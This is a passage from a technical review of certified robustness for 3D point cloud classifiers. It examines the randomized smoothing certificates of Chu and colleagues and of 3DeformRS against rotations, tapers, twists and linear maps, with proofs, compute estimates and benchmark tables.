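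A better grid could need far fewer rotations. In the space of rotation vectors, the rotations up to 15° fill a ball of radius 15°, and each certificate in the example covers a ball of radius about 0.9°. The larger ball has about 4,400 times the volume of the smaller one, so any grid that relies on the same bound on displacement needs at least that many rotations. The actual grid has about 20 times as many, partly because it uses as many axes for tiny rotations as for large ones, although all tiny rotations are nearly the same. Chu and colleagues' implementation uses a slightly tighter bound on the arccosine, which lowers M from 19 to 17 in this example and reduces the grid to about 62,000 rotations. With either improvement, the number of rotations still grows with the cube of R.

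These numbers are hard to reconcile with the "inference time" of 9.56 milliseconds per cloud that Chu and colleagues report for general rotation up to 15°. Their z-rotation certificate takes 3.12 milliseconds with 1,000 votes, or about 3 microseconds per vote. At that speed, taking 10,000 votes per rotation would require about 31 milliseconds for even one grid rotation and about 45 minutes for all 86,000.

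The reported time may cover only prediction. The smoothed classifier uses ordinary coordinate noise, so it needs a single vote to classify a cloud, and only the certificate needs the grid. Chu and colleagues do not say whether the time includes the grid, how many votes it covers or which hardware they used, so it is not a reliable guide to how much computation a certificate for general rotation takes.

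### Results

Chu and colleagues included general rotation in their 2022 experiments, which used PointNet and 64 points per object. In the last two rows of the table, the attacker rotates the object about the x-, y- and z-axes in succession. All results are percentages.

| Rotations covered | Certified accuracy | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any axis, up to 5° | 78.5 | 89.4 |
| Any axis, up to 10° | 69.2 | 79.5 |
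| Any axis, up to 15° | 55.5 | 63.1 |
| Three turns of up to ±2° each | 81.4 | 92.6 |
| Three turns of up to ±5° each | 69.2 | 79.5 |

Certified accuracy for z-rotation is still 81.3% at ±180°. With rotation about any axis, it is below that at 5° and falls another 23 points between 5° and 15°. The certified ratio falls by 26 points over the same range, so accuracy drops because fewer predictions are certified, not because more wrong predictions are certified.

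Several causes may contribute to the drop. Coordinate noise blurs the object's shape, which a random rotation leaves intact. A certificate also fails if a single grid rotation fails, and a larger R adds more rotations that the network may handle poorly. A finer grid would lower the radius required at each rotation, so more computation might have certified more objects at 15°. Without σ and the grid sizes, nobody can tell how much of the drop each cause explains.

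The results for three successive turns come from the certificates for general rotation. Three turns of up to ±θ combine into one rotation of at most 2θ, as long as θ is at most 90°. Chu and colleagues show this using the trace of the combined rotation matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), which equals 1 + 2 cos(rotation angle). Over the allowed range, the trace has a minimum of 3cos²θ − sin³θ, reached when all three turns have size θ and the least favourable signs. This minimum corresponds to a rotation angle of at most 2θ.

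A certificate for every rotation up to 10° therefore covers all combinations of three turns up to ±5°, which is why the two rows in the table are identical. It covers more rotations than necessary, because three turns of 5° combine into at most 8.8°, and the attacker's possible combinations occupy only about a quarter of the volume that the 10° grid covers. A grid built for these combinations would be smaller and could certify more objects.

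### Noise on the rotations themselves

The alternative is to keep the random rotations and calculate their effect exactly using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Chu and colleagues restate the relevant theorem from *TSS* (2020), a framework for smoothing over image transformations.

Let P₀ be the distribution of the random rotations without an attack, and P₁ the distribution of the attack and the random rotation combined. For each rotation, compare its density under P₁ with its density under P₀. The worst-case classifier returns A for the rotations with the lowest ratio P₁/P₀, until they have a total probability of pA under P₀. Let ξ(pA) be the probability of this set under P₁. This is the smallest share of the vote that A can have after the attack. In the same way, 1 − ξ(1 − pB) is the largest share that any other class can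 reach. The answer is stable if

ξ(pA) + ξ(1 − pB) > 1.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states the same lower bound for arbitrary noise distributions. For Gaussian noise on additive parameters, the bound gives the usual radius. *TSS* also evaluates it for exponential noise with mean 1/λ, where the radius is −ln(1 − pA + pB)/λ. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this is 1.6 times the mean. The condition does not require an additive family, and Chu and colleagues note that it holds for every composable one. They do not use it for general rotations because the attacked distribution looks intractable.

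Much of this difficulty comes from describing rotations by axis and angle. The uniform distribution over all rotations stays the same when it is combined with a fixed rotation. If densities are measured relative to this distribution, the attack moves the noise without stretching or compressing it. If the noise also favours no axis, the function ξ depends on the attack only through its angle, so it needs to be computed only once for each angle and applies to every cloud and network.

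The simplest example is noise that is uniform over all rotations up to a limit λ and zero beyond it. An attack by an angle α moves this ball of rotations by α. With t = α/λ, the share of the ball that leaves its original position is about

v = 3t/4 − t³/16.

This is the formula for overlapping balls in ordinary space. For the angles used here, the curvature of the space of rotations changes the result by only about 1%. In the worst case, A loses a share v of the vote and the runner-up gains it, so the answer is stable if 2v < pA − pB.

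With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, a limit λ of about 27° is enough to certify every rotation up to 15°. One vote over 1,000 random rotations could provide this certificate, whereas the grid needs 860 million network runs. The certificate does not depend on the number of points, and the noise does not blur the object. However, the base classifier would need to recognize objects turned by up to 27° about any axis.

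When the vote is almost unanimous, noise that becomes gradually rarer at larger angles would work better than the uniform noise. Rotation vectors nearly add when the angles are small, so the radius should be close to the Gaussian σΦ⁻¹(pA). With 1,000 unanimous votes, certifying 15° would then take a σ of about 6° and an average rotation of about 10°, compared with a limit of 22° and an average rotation of 16° for the uniform noise. A formal certificate could not rely on this approximation and would need the exact value of ξ or a proven lower bound, which a computer could obtain by sampling rotations without running the network.

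Three independent random angles, by contrast, are a poor choice. Fischer and colleagues suggest in an appendix that such angles can certify every 3D rotation for a network that is already mostly insensitive to rotation. Their formula sets σ to √3π/Φ⁻¹(τ), where τ is the required share of the vote. For τ = 0.75, σ is about 462°, so each angle is practically uniform over the full circle.

The resulting rotations are still not uniform. If the angles describe successive turns about the x-, y- and z-axes, the rotations are concentrated where the middle turn is close to ±90°. An attack of 90° about the z-axis moves these concentrations elsewhere. The Neyman-Pearson calculation shows that a worst-case classifier's vote for class A can then drop from 75% to about 44%, so the proposed certificate can be false. A threshold of about 82% would withstand this particular attack. A certificate has to rule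 out this failure, even though it may never occur with a network whose votes are nearly unanimous.

### General theorems and the missing certificate

Two methods for images offer certificates for any composable family, so they could in principle handle 3D rotations. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) divides the Gaussian radius by a factor that measures how strongly a small change in the attack can change the equivalent noise parameter. This factor is 1 for additive families. For rotation vectors, it is 1.05 at a noise angle of 60° and 1.57 at 180°, but it becomes infinite at 360°, where vectors in every direction represent no rotation. The theorem uses the largest factor over all the noise, and Gaussian noise has no largest angle, so applying the theorem directly to rotation vectors gives a radius of zero.

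In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) bound how fast A's share of the vote can fall at each stage of a growing attack, then add up these bounds along a path from no attack to the full one, instead of using a single worst factor. To find the worst-case classifier at each stage, they sample random transformations and sort them by how strongly a small change in the attack alters their log-density. They do this once for each transformation and network, which took between 3 and 200 seconds in the four cases they timed. Each input then needs only an ordinary vote with 1,000 samples.

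On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 49% of test images against shifts of up to 56 pixels, compared with 28% for *TSS*. They tested blur, shifts, and changes in brightness, contrast and gamma, but not rotations. Their method does not cover image rotations because of resampling, but point cloud rotations meet its main condition. Their bounds are numerical estimates, so a strict guarantee would also have to account for their error. To account for part of this error, they propose using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sampled distribution can deviate from the true one.

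A short literature search found no published certificate for point clouds that draws noise on the rotation group and applies the general Neyman-Pearson condition. One may exist, but the closest candidates do something else:

- Pérez and colleagues smooth over the parameters of spatial deformations.
- *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma after averaging over rotations, but it uses coordinate noise and requires a base classifier that already ignores rotation.
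- *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (2022) uses curved geometry to choose the covariance of Gaussian noise on the input, not to draw random rotations.
- The 2026 benchmark by Chowdhury and colleagues compares the robustness of networks statistically and provides no certificates.

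## Tapering, linear maps and combined deformations

Chu and colleagues certify tapering with the same kind of grid as rotation about any axis, and the grid stays small because tapering has only one parameter. Linear maps need no grid, because a vote over random matrices can certify them once the proof accounts for how an attack distorts the noise.

### Why two tapers do not make a taper

Tapering comes from computer graphics, where Barr, in *Global and local deformations of solid primitives*, introduced it in 1984 along with twisting and bending. A *z-taper* multiplies x and y by 1 + θz, so a taper by α followed by a taper by β multiplies them by

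(1 + αz)(1 + βz) = 1 + (α + β)z + αβz².

A single taper has no z² term, so the result is not a taper unless α or β is zero. Interpolation does not cause this, because each taper gives exact coordinates.

The extra term is small for mild tapers. It moves a point in the unit ball by at most 0.385αβ. Over 64 points, the ℓ2 norm of the displacement is therefore at most 0.03 for two tapers of 0.1 and 0.77 for two tapers of 0.5. But the proof for additive families requires the extra term to be exactly zero, so noise on θ alone gives no certificate.

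An exponential taper, which multiplies x and y by e^(θz), would avoid the problem. Applying two such tapers in a row, with parameters α and β, multiplies x and y by e^((α+β)z), so the family is additive. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) uses the same idea for image transformations whose parameters multiply, writing each factor as a power of a fixed base so that the exponents add. With 1,000 unanimous votes, a σ of about 0.2 would certify every exponential taper up to ±0.5. At θ = 0.5, the exponential taper scales the top of the object by 1.65 and the bottom by 0.61, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 for the linear one. The shapes are similar, but a certificate for one family does not cover the other. Chu and colleagues test only the linear formula.

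Not all published results for tapering use the same parameters. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduces 3DCertify, a deterministic verifier that defines tapering with two parameters and scales x and y by 1 + (½θ₁² + θ₂)z. Pérez and colleagues use the same formula. The two parameters affect the cloud only through the sum ½θ₁² + θ₂, so they produce the same family of shapes as a single θ. If both range over ±0.2, the equivalent θ runs from −0.2 to 0.22, slightly wider than the range Chu and colleagues certify under the same label.

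### The taper certificate

To certify every taper between −R and R, Chu and colleagues divide this range into M equal intervals. They taper the cloud by each of the M + 1 end points, θⱼ = (2j/M − 1)R for j from 0 to M, and take a vote with coordinate noise each time. The covering error follows in three steps:

1. Changing the parameter from θⱼ to θ moves a point by √(x² + y²) · |z| · |θ − θⱼ|.
2. In the unit ball, x² + y² and z² add up to at most 1, so their product is at most ¼, reached when both are ½. The point therefore moves by at most |θ − θⱼ|/2.
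3. Grid values are 2R/M apart, so every θ is within R/M of one of them. Each point then moves by at most R/(2M), and the whole cloud by at most R√N/(2M).

The certificate holds if the same class A wins every vote and, at every grid value,

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) ≥ R√N/(2M).

The printed theorem starts this test at j = 1, which would leave the strongest negative tapers uncovered. The proof includes j = 0, so the j = 1 is only a slip in the statement.

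If R = 0.5, σ = 0.1, and pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1 at every grid value, the Gaussian radius is 0.128, so M must be at least 15.6 for 64 points and 62.4 for 1,024 points. Rounding up gives 16 and 63 intervals, or 17 and 64 votes. With 10,000 noisy copies per vote, certifying one object takes 170,000 network runs for 64 points and 640,000 for 1,024.

With the same σ and pA, the three-parameter grid for general rotation up to 15° needs about 860 million runs for 64 points. With one parameter, halving the spacing doubles the number of votes, and going from 64 to 1,024 points makes the grid about 4 times larger, compared with 64 times for three parameters.

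A grid that takes little compute also leaves more freedom in choosing σ. Halving σ halves the radius at the same pA, but doubling the number of taper votes makes up for it. The evaluator can also use fewer votes by computing the sum of (x² + y²)z² for the cloud instead of assuming ¼ for every point. If the points lie evenly on the unit sphere, the average is 0.133, and M falls from 16 to 12.

The same method can protect a cloud that a deployed system receives. Since no taper undoes another, the grid must contain the inverse operations, which divide x and y by 1 + θz. The covering argument still holds because it never composes transformations. Division magnifies the part of the object that the attacker may have narrowed, so the grid must be finer. For a received cloud in the unit ball and R = 0.5, the covering error is up to 2.7 times larger, and 64 points need 43 intervals instead of 16.

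### Linear maps

A *linear map* multiplies every point by a matrix I + A, where I is the 3×3 identity matrix and A contains nine numbers. Linear maps include rotations, shears and stretches in any direction. Chu and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the *Frobenius norm* ‖A‖, the square root of the sum of the nine squared entries. A 20% stretch along one axis and a z-shear of 0.2 both have a norm of 0.2. A rotation by θ about any axis has a norm of 2√2 sin(θ/2), so the limit of 0.2 includes every rotation up to about 8.1°.

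Two linear maps in a row make another linear map, but their parameters do not add:

(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA.

To smooth over linear maps, Chu and colleagues draw a random matrix E whose nine entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. If an attacker has already applied A, the base classifier sees the cloud after the map

(I + E)(I + A) = I + A + E(I + A).

Without an attack, the random part is E. The attack shifts the mean by A and changes the covariance, because E(I + A) replaces E. For example, if the attacker stretches the x-axis by 20%, the three entries in the first column of E are multiplied by 1.2 and the other six stay the same.

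The proof first finds p̃A, the smallest share of the vote that class A can have after the change in covariance alone, and then applies the Gaussian theorem to the shift. *TSS* uses the same two steps for images whose brightness and contrast both change, because a change in contrast rescales the noise on the brightness.

For the first step, let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the singular values of I + A, the factors by which it stretches space along three perpendicular directions. Each factor rescales three of the nine noise entries. If a factor k is above 1, the worst-case classifier returns A only when the sum of the squares of these three entries is small. Class A then keeps at least

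F(F⁻¹(pA)/k²)

of the vote, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If k is below 1, the worst-case classifier returns A only when the sum is large, and the share is at least 1 − F(F⁻¹(1 − pA)/k²). Chu and colleagues apply this bound once for each factor and take the lowest result over all factors that an attack of norm R allows.

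In the second step, no direction of the noise has a standard deviation below (1 − ‖A‖)σ. The answer is therefore stable if

‖A‖/(1 − ‖A‖) ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p̃A).

If ρ denotes the right-hand side, the certified radius is R = ρ/(1 + ρ). Because p̃A depends on R, this formula does not give R directly. In practice, the evaluator fixes R, computes p̃A and checks the inequality.

With 1,000 unanimous votes, pA is at least 0.9931. For R = 0.2, p̃A is lowest, at about 0.90, when all three directions stretch by 11.5%. Certifying this radius therefore takes a σ of about 0.19, whereas 0.08 would be enough if the parameters added. For R = 0.1 the required σ is only 0.06, so doubling the radius more than triples the required noise. If the vote is split and pA is 0.9, p̃A falls to about 0.64, and R = 0.2 would need a σ of 0.67.

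At σ = 0.19, a typical random matrix E has a norm of about 0.57, nearly three times that of the largest attack the certificate covers. The base classifier therefore has to recognize objects under much stronger distortions than the attacker may use.

A certificate around a received cloud also covers the clean cloud if the attack was small enough, because the inverse of I + A is a linear map too. The inverse can be written as I + B, where ‖B‖ is at most ‖A‖/(1 − ‖A‖). A certified radius of R therefore guarantees that the received cloud gets the same answer as the clean one for attacks with ‖A‖ up to R/(1 + R), which is 0.167 for R = 0.2.

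### Checking the proof for linear maps

The formula for p̃A treats the nine noise entries as if I + A only rescaled them along fixed axes, which makes their covariance matrix diagonal. This is sound because Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation, so the axes can follow the three directions in which I + A stretches space. Chu and colleagues also assume "by symmetry" that the nine scaling factors are three values, each repeated three times. They do not explain this, but it is true because I + A acts on each of the three rows of E in the same way.

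The paper then bounds the scaling factors with Mirsky's theorem, which limits how much a matrix's singular values can change when the matrix changes. The printed inequality sums (k − 1)² over all nine factors and bounds the square root by ‖A‖. This bound fails for a 20% stretch along one axis, where ‖A‖ is 0.2 but the sum includes the stretch three times, so its square root is 0.35. Mirsky's theorem gives the bound for the three singular values of I + A, each counted once. The mistake does not affect the final radius because the lemma that computes p̃A uses this correct version, apart from printing R where it needs R².

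The search for the worst attack has a gap because Chu and colleagues assert, without an argument, that p̃A is lowest when all stretched directions stretch equally and all shrunken directions shrink equally. For stretching, this follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, since the bound depends only on the product of the factors. For shrinking, it can be proved for R up to ½ but fails when R is close to 1. At R = 0.95, shrinking a single direction reduces the product to 0.05, while shrinking all three equally reduces it only to 0.09. The experiments use radii of 0.1 and 0.2, where the assertion holds.

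The bound is also looser than necessary. Applying it three times in a row allows a different worst-case classifier for each direction, although the same classifier must handle all three changes at once. If all nine entries grow by 11.5%, a joint calculation with nine degrees of freedom gives a p̃A of about 0.97 instead of 0.90. A proof that treated the directions jointly would therefore certify a larger radius from the same votes. Another possible approach is the numerical method of Korzh and colleagues, which covers compositions of composable transformations, but they tested it only on images.

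### Tapers combined with rotations and twists

Tapers, twists and rotations about the z-axis all keep each point at its height, so applying them in any order gives the same result. But combining two deformations that both contain a taper still leaves the z² term. Chu and colleagues therefore go back to coordinate noise and a grid with one dimension for each parameter.

For a taper with a rotation, let Δφ and Δθ be the differences between the attacker's taper and angle and those of the nearest grid point, with angles in radians. The law of cosines gives the distance between the two positions of a point. If r is the distance of the original point from the axis, φ the attacker's taper and φⱼ the one on the grid, the squared distance is at most

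(Δφ)²z²r² + (Δθ)²r²(1 + φz)(1 + φⱼz).

The grid values are 2/M apart in both parameters, so both differences are at most 1/M. If the certificate covers tapers up to ±φ, the first term is at most 1/(4M²) and the second at most (1 + φ)²/M². The covering error of the whole cloud is then at most

√(N(4φ² + 8φ + 5))/(2M).

Here M sets the spacing directly, but in the taper certificate M is the number of intervals, so its values in the two theorems are not comparable.

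Adding a twist changes the angle between the two positions to Δθ + zΔψ, where Δψ is the difference between the twists. This angle is at most (1 + |z|)/M. The largest value of (1 + |z|)²r² in the unit ball is 27/16, at a height of ½, so the bound for tapers up to ±α becomes

√(N(1 + (27/4)(1 + α)²))/(2M).

The number of votes grows quickly with each added parameter. The table shows how many grid points are needed to cover the full ranges, assuming σ = 0.1 and pA = 0.9 at every grid point.

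| Deformation | Range | Votes, 64 points | Votes, 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taper | ±0.2 | 8 | 26 |
| Taper with rotation | ±0.2, ±1° | 34 | 462 |
| Twist with taper and rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 2,442 | 95,616 |

The inference times that Chu and colleagues report do not follow this pattern. They are 10.6 milliseconds for tapering up to 0.5, 8.7 for tapering with rotation and 9.4 for the combination of all three. If these times included the grids, the triple combination would take over a hundred times as long as tapering. They almost certainly cover only the prediction, as the 9.6 milliseconds for general rotation probably does too.

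Most of the grid for the triple combination is unnecessary, because only the taper fails to compose. Random rotations from the full circle and Gaussian random twists could deal with the attacker's rotation and twist, as they do without a taper. Coordinate noise, added last, would then have to cover just the distance to the nearest taper on a one-dimensional grid. Turning a point does not change the distribution of the noise added to it, so the Gaussian theorem applies to the twist and the coordinates together. The condition is

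√((ψ/σ₁)² + (d/σ)²) < Φ⁻¹(pA),

where ψ is the attacker's twist, σ₁ the standard deviation of the twist noise and d the covering error of the taper grid.

With 64 points, σ = 0.1, σ₁ = 22° and pA = 0.9, ten taper values would cover twists up to ±20°, tapers up to ±0.2 and every z-rotation. The full grid takes 2,442 votes and covers rotations only up to ±1°. However, the ten-value method would require the base classifier to recognize objects under all three kinds of noise at once.

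### Results

The figures are again percentages for PointNet with 64 points per object. Chu and colleagues give no certified ratio for linear maps.

| Deformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taper | ±0.1 | 78.1 | 95.2 |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5 | 93.3 |
| Taper | ±0.5 | 66.0 | 91.2 |
| Linear map | norm up to 0.1 | 74.0 | – |
| Linear map | norm up to 0.2 | 59.9 | – |
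| Taper with rotation | ±0.1, ±1° | 76.1 | 89.5 |
| Taper with rotation | ±0.2, ±1° | 72.9 | 86.1 |
| Twist with taper and rotation | ±10°, ±0.1, ±1° | 68.8 | 74.9 |
| Twist with taper and rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1 | 68.7 |

For tapering, certified accuracy falls by 10.5 points as the range widens from ±0.2 to ±0.5, but the certified ratio falls by only 2.1. The share of clouds with a stable but wrong answer rises from 16.8% to 25.2%. The certificate still works at ±0.5, but certified accuracy falls because the classifier is less accurate. Chu and colleagues may have used a larger σ for this range, or training on strong tapers may have made the classes harder to tell apart. If σ is the cause, a finer grid with less noise would recover some of the accuracy but require a few dozen extra votes.

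The drop in certified accuracy for linear maps is consistent with the steep rise in the noise they require, but it also depends heavily on the network. At a norm of 0.2, CurveNet's certified accuracy is 77.7%, almost 18 points above PointNet's. For tapers up to ±0.2, CurveNet reaches 88.6%, 12 points above PointNet.

Because linear maps include rotations, the certificate at 0.2 also covers rotations of up to 8.1° about any axis, and it takes one vote instead of a grid of thousands. PointNet's accuracy is lower this way, at 59.9% compared with 69.2% for the rotation grid at 10°. But unlike the rotation grid, the linear certificate also covers stretches and shears.

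Most of the loss in the triple combination comes from missing certificates. Adding a twist of ±20° to the taper of ±0.2 and the rotation of ±1° lowers the certified ratio by 17.4 points. Without the taper, Chu and colleagues can use noise on the angles, and they certify a stable answer from PointNet for 96.5% of the clouds against the same twist and rotation. With the taper, they have to cover the twist with coordinate noise as well, and a cloud loses its certificate if even one of the many votes on the grid fails.

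## Smoothing over deformation parameters in 3DeformRS

3DeformRS computes a certified radius for every deformation, including tapering, from one vote over randomly sampled parameters, without using a grid. Pérez and colleagues can do this because their certificate covers shifts in the deformation's parameters, which are not always equivalent to attacks on the cloud. They are equivalent for rotation about one axis, but for tapering the radius guarantees nothing about an attacked cloud.

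### From pixels to points

The method adapts *DeformRS*, which Alfarra and colleagues designed for images. A deformation with parameters φ moves each pixel location p by a displacement ν(φ), and an interpolation function I computes the colours at the new locations. The smoothed classifier votes over

f(I(x, p + ν(φ + ε))),

where x is the image and ε is random noise on the parameters.

A point cloud network takes the coordinates themselves as input, so there is no pixel grid to fill. Pérez and colleagues therefore drop I and vote over

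f(p + ν(φ + ε)),

where p now stands for all N points of the cloud. For an unaltered cloud, φ is zero. The displacement of a point is its new position minus its old one:

- *z-rotation* by γ: (x(cos γ − 1) − y sin γ, x sin γ + y(cos γ − 1), 0)
- *z-shear* by a and b: (az, bz, 0)
- *z-taper* by a and b: ((½a² + b)zx, (½a² + b)zy, 0)
- *affine map* with twelve parameters: (ax + by + cz + d, ex + fy + gz + h, ix + jy + kz + l)

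Adding its displacement to each point gives the same cloud as applying the deformation directly. With this notation, one formula covers every deformation, including coordinate smoothing, where the parameters are the 3N displacements.

3DeformRS adds uniform noise between −λ and λ to rotation angles and Gaussian noise to the parameters of all other deformations. With three rotation angles, the noise is uniform over a cube. Shifting the angles by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ moves at most a fraction (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + |δ₃|)/(2λ) of the cube outside its original position. The radius λ(pA − pB) therefore limits the sum of the absolute shifts. For Gaussian noise, the radius limits the Euclidean length of the parameter vector, as usual.

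### Shifting a parameter and attacking a cloud

The certificate compares two votes on the original cloud p, one with noise centred on zero and one with noise centred on δ. If δ is within the radius, both votes have the same winner. The proof smooths F(t) = f(p + ν(t)) around zero and around δ, exactly as for fixed-axis rotation. The proof does not involve applying one deformation after another, so it holds for any family of deformations.

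A deployed system can't run the second vote because it doesn't have the original cloud. It receives a cloud that the attacker has already deformed by δ, then applies its own random deformation. The network's input has therefore been deformed twice, whereas the certificate describes a single deformation with parameter δ + ε. For an additive family, both produce the same cloud, so the certificate also covers the attack.

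Applying two tapers in turn is not the same as applying one taper with their summed parameters. Take a = 0, so that b is the ordinary taper parameter. At height z = 1, a taper of 0.2 followed by one of 0.1 scales x and y by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, while a single taper of 0.3 scales them by 1.30. The gap grows with the size of the tapers. If the attack is a taper of 1 and the random taper is −1, the parameters add up to zero, so under the certificate's assumption the cloud is unchanged. The actual cloud is 25% narrower at heights 0.5 and −0.5.

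The parameter a causes a second mismatch, because its effect, ½a², is never negative. A random taper with a = −0.2 does not cancel an attack with a = 0.2. At height 1, the two together scale x and y by 1.02², or about 1.04.

Even a small gap in the coordinates can invalidate the certificate, because the theorem makes no assumption about how smoothly the network responds. Suppose a base classifier returns "chair" for every cloud made by tapering a particular chair once, and "table" for every other cloud. All 1,000 votes on the original chair are for "chair", and the certified radius is about 2.46σ. If an attacker tapers the chair even slightly, the random taper that follows introduces a z² term, which no single taper has, and practically every vote is for "table". Real networks are unlikely to fail this way, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

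The table groups the benchmark's ten deformations by the result of applying two of them in a row. The parameter counts are for clouds of 1,024 points.

| Deformation | Parameters | Noise | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rotation | 1 | uniform | parameters add |
| Twisting | 1 | Gaussian | parameters add |
| Shearing | 2 | Gaussian | parameters add |
| Translation | 3 | Gaussian | parameters add |
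| Displacement of each point | 3,072 | Gaussian | parameters add |
| xyz-rotation | 3 | uniform | same family, parameters don't add |
| Affine without translation | 9 | Gaussian | same family, parameters don't add |
| Affine | 12 | Gaussian | same family, parameters don't add |
| xz-rotation | 2 | uniform | usually outside the family |
| Tapering | 2 | Gaussian | usually outside the family |

For the first five, the radius is valid against an attack. For the three composable families in the middle, an attack only changes the distribution of the noise within the family, so the same vote still implies some guarantee, but with a smaller radius. For linear maps, for example, the certificate leaves out the change in covariance that an attack causes. With σ = 0.08 and 1,000 unanimous votes, the 3DeformRS radius for affine maps without translation is about 0.2. With the same vote, Chu and colleagues'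 theorem for linear maps guarantees robustness only to attacks with a norm of up to about 0.12, although part of this difference arises because their bound is loose.

An xyz-rotation turns the cloud about the x-axis, then the y-axis, then the z-axis. As with SegCertify's three angles, the radius holds for attacks about the first axis, here x. An attack about the z-axis comes before the random x- and y-turns instead of after them, which changes the final orientation by about 4° for a 12° attack about z and a random 20° turn about x.

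An xz-rotation has only two angles, and applying two xz-rotations in a row usually tilts the object in a way that no single one can. A base classifier could therefore react to the tilt as the one in the chair example reacts to the z² term. The certificate for xz-rotations covers attacks that rotate about whichever axis comes first, but not general combinations of rotations about both axes.

Pérez and colleagues claim that their parametric certification is "equivalent to input certification" because point cloud networks rely only on the locations of the points. They show this when the parameters are the displacements of all the points. If p′ = p + φ is the attacked cloud, the vote over f(p + φ + ε) is also a vote over f(p′ + ε), which is ordinary coordinate smoothing around p′. This step works because displacements add. It also works for rotation about one axis, where angles add, but not for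 tapering.

Alfarra and colleagues were more cautious about the original method. They call it a more relaxed version of certification in an appendix on limitations, and they do not consider other geometric methods directly comparable because the threat model differs. For images, this relaxation also removes the problem of interpolation error, since each vote resamples the original image only once. A short search found no reply to this objection from either group and no later paper that discusses it for point clouds. The closest remark is in the code documentation by Pérez and colleagues, who write that they left squeezing and stretching out of the paper because the certified radius was ill defined for them.

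Other certificates do cover the attack. The method of Korzh and colleagues covers it for composable families, so the method could apply to affine maps and xyz-rotations. Its certified parameter set need not be a ball, which would suit affine maps because stretching and shrinking change the noise differently. The method does not cover tapering, for which the remaining option is the grid of Chu and colleagues.

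### The benchmark

Pérez and colleagues used 3DeformRS to compare four networks on ModelNet40 and on the variant of ScanObjectNN without background points. Besides PointNet and CurveNet, they tested *PointNet++*, which summarizes small neighbourhoods of points and then combines the summaries, and *DGCNN*, which links points with similar features and updates these links from layer to layer. Each cloud had 1,024 points, and each certificate used 1,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001.

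3DeformRS summarizes its results with the *average certified radius*, the mean radius over the test set, counting misclassified objects as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the table, the first number in each cell is for ModelNet40 and the second is for ScanObjectNN. Rotations and twists are in radians.

| Deformation | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | CurveNet |
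|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rotation | 2.64 / 0.30 | 1.45 / 0.38 | 1.29 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| xz-rotation | 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.31 |
| xyz-rotation | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Shearing | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.37 | 0.56 / 0.51 |
| Twisting | 2.48 / 0.90 | 1.66 / 0.89 | 1.78 / 0.92 | 1.51 / 1.24 |
| Tapering | 0.50 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 1.09 / 1.02 |
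| Translation | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 1.32 / 0.19 |
| Affine | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.14 |
| Affine without translation | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.20 |
| Displacement of each point | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 |

PointNet's average certified radius on ModelNet40 is 2.64 radians (151°) for z-rotation but only 0.21 radians (12°) for xyz-rotation. The 12° limits the sum of the three angles, so a rotation split equally among them is certified only up to 4° per angle. PointNet's z-rotation radius is large because its training included random z-rotations but no tilting. Among the tested models, it ranks first for z-rotation but last for xyz-rotation, where the noise also tilts the objects.

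The uniform formula understates how stable the other networks can be under z-rotation, because it gives a finite radius even for noise over the full circle, where the smoothed classifier is invariant. A low average radius therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could change the prediction by turning the object further.

In Pérez and colleagues' table, PointNet has the smallest radius for seven of the ten deformations on ModelNet40 and the largest for two. They write that it has the smallest for nine and the largest for two, which is impossible since there are only ten deformations. On ScanObjectNN, PointNet has the smallest radius for eight deformations, as they write. CurveNet has the largest radius for seven deformations on each dataset.

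Ordinary test accuracy only partly predicts this ranking. CurveNet is the most accurate network on ModelNet40, at 93.8%, and PointNet is the least accurate on both datasets, at 85.9% on ModelNet40 and 71.4% on ScanObjectNN. On ScanObjectNN, however, CurveNet has a larger average radius than PointNet++ for eight of the ten deformations, although its accuracy is lower (81.5% compared with 83.5%).

Most radii are smaller on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40, and Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of real scans, in which parts of an object hide others. But the training also differed. PointNet was trained with random z-rotations only on ModelNet40, and its z-rotation radius falls from 2.64 to 0.30. CurveNet was trained with random scaling and shifts of up to 0.2 only on ModelNet40, and its translation radius falls from 1.32 to 0.19. These two drops combine the effects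 of the data and the training.

PointNet++ and DGCNN give a cleaner comparison because neither had augmentation on either dataset. Their z-rotation radii still fall by about three quarters and their twisting radii by nearly half. Ordinary accuracy falls by only 6.5 points for PointNet++ and 12 for DGCNN, so misclassified objects can explain only a small part of the drop. The xyz-rotation radius of PointNet++ barely changes. The tapering radii of PointNet and PointNet++ are larger on ScanObjectNN, possibly because its 15 categories are easier to distinguish than the 40 in ModelNet40.

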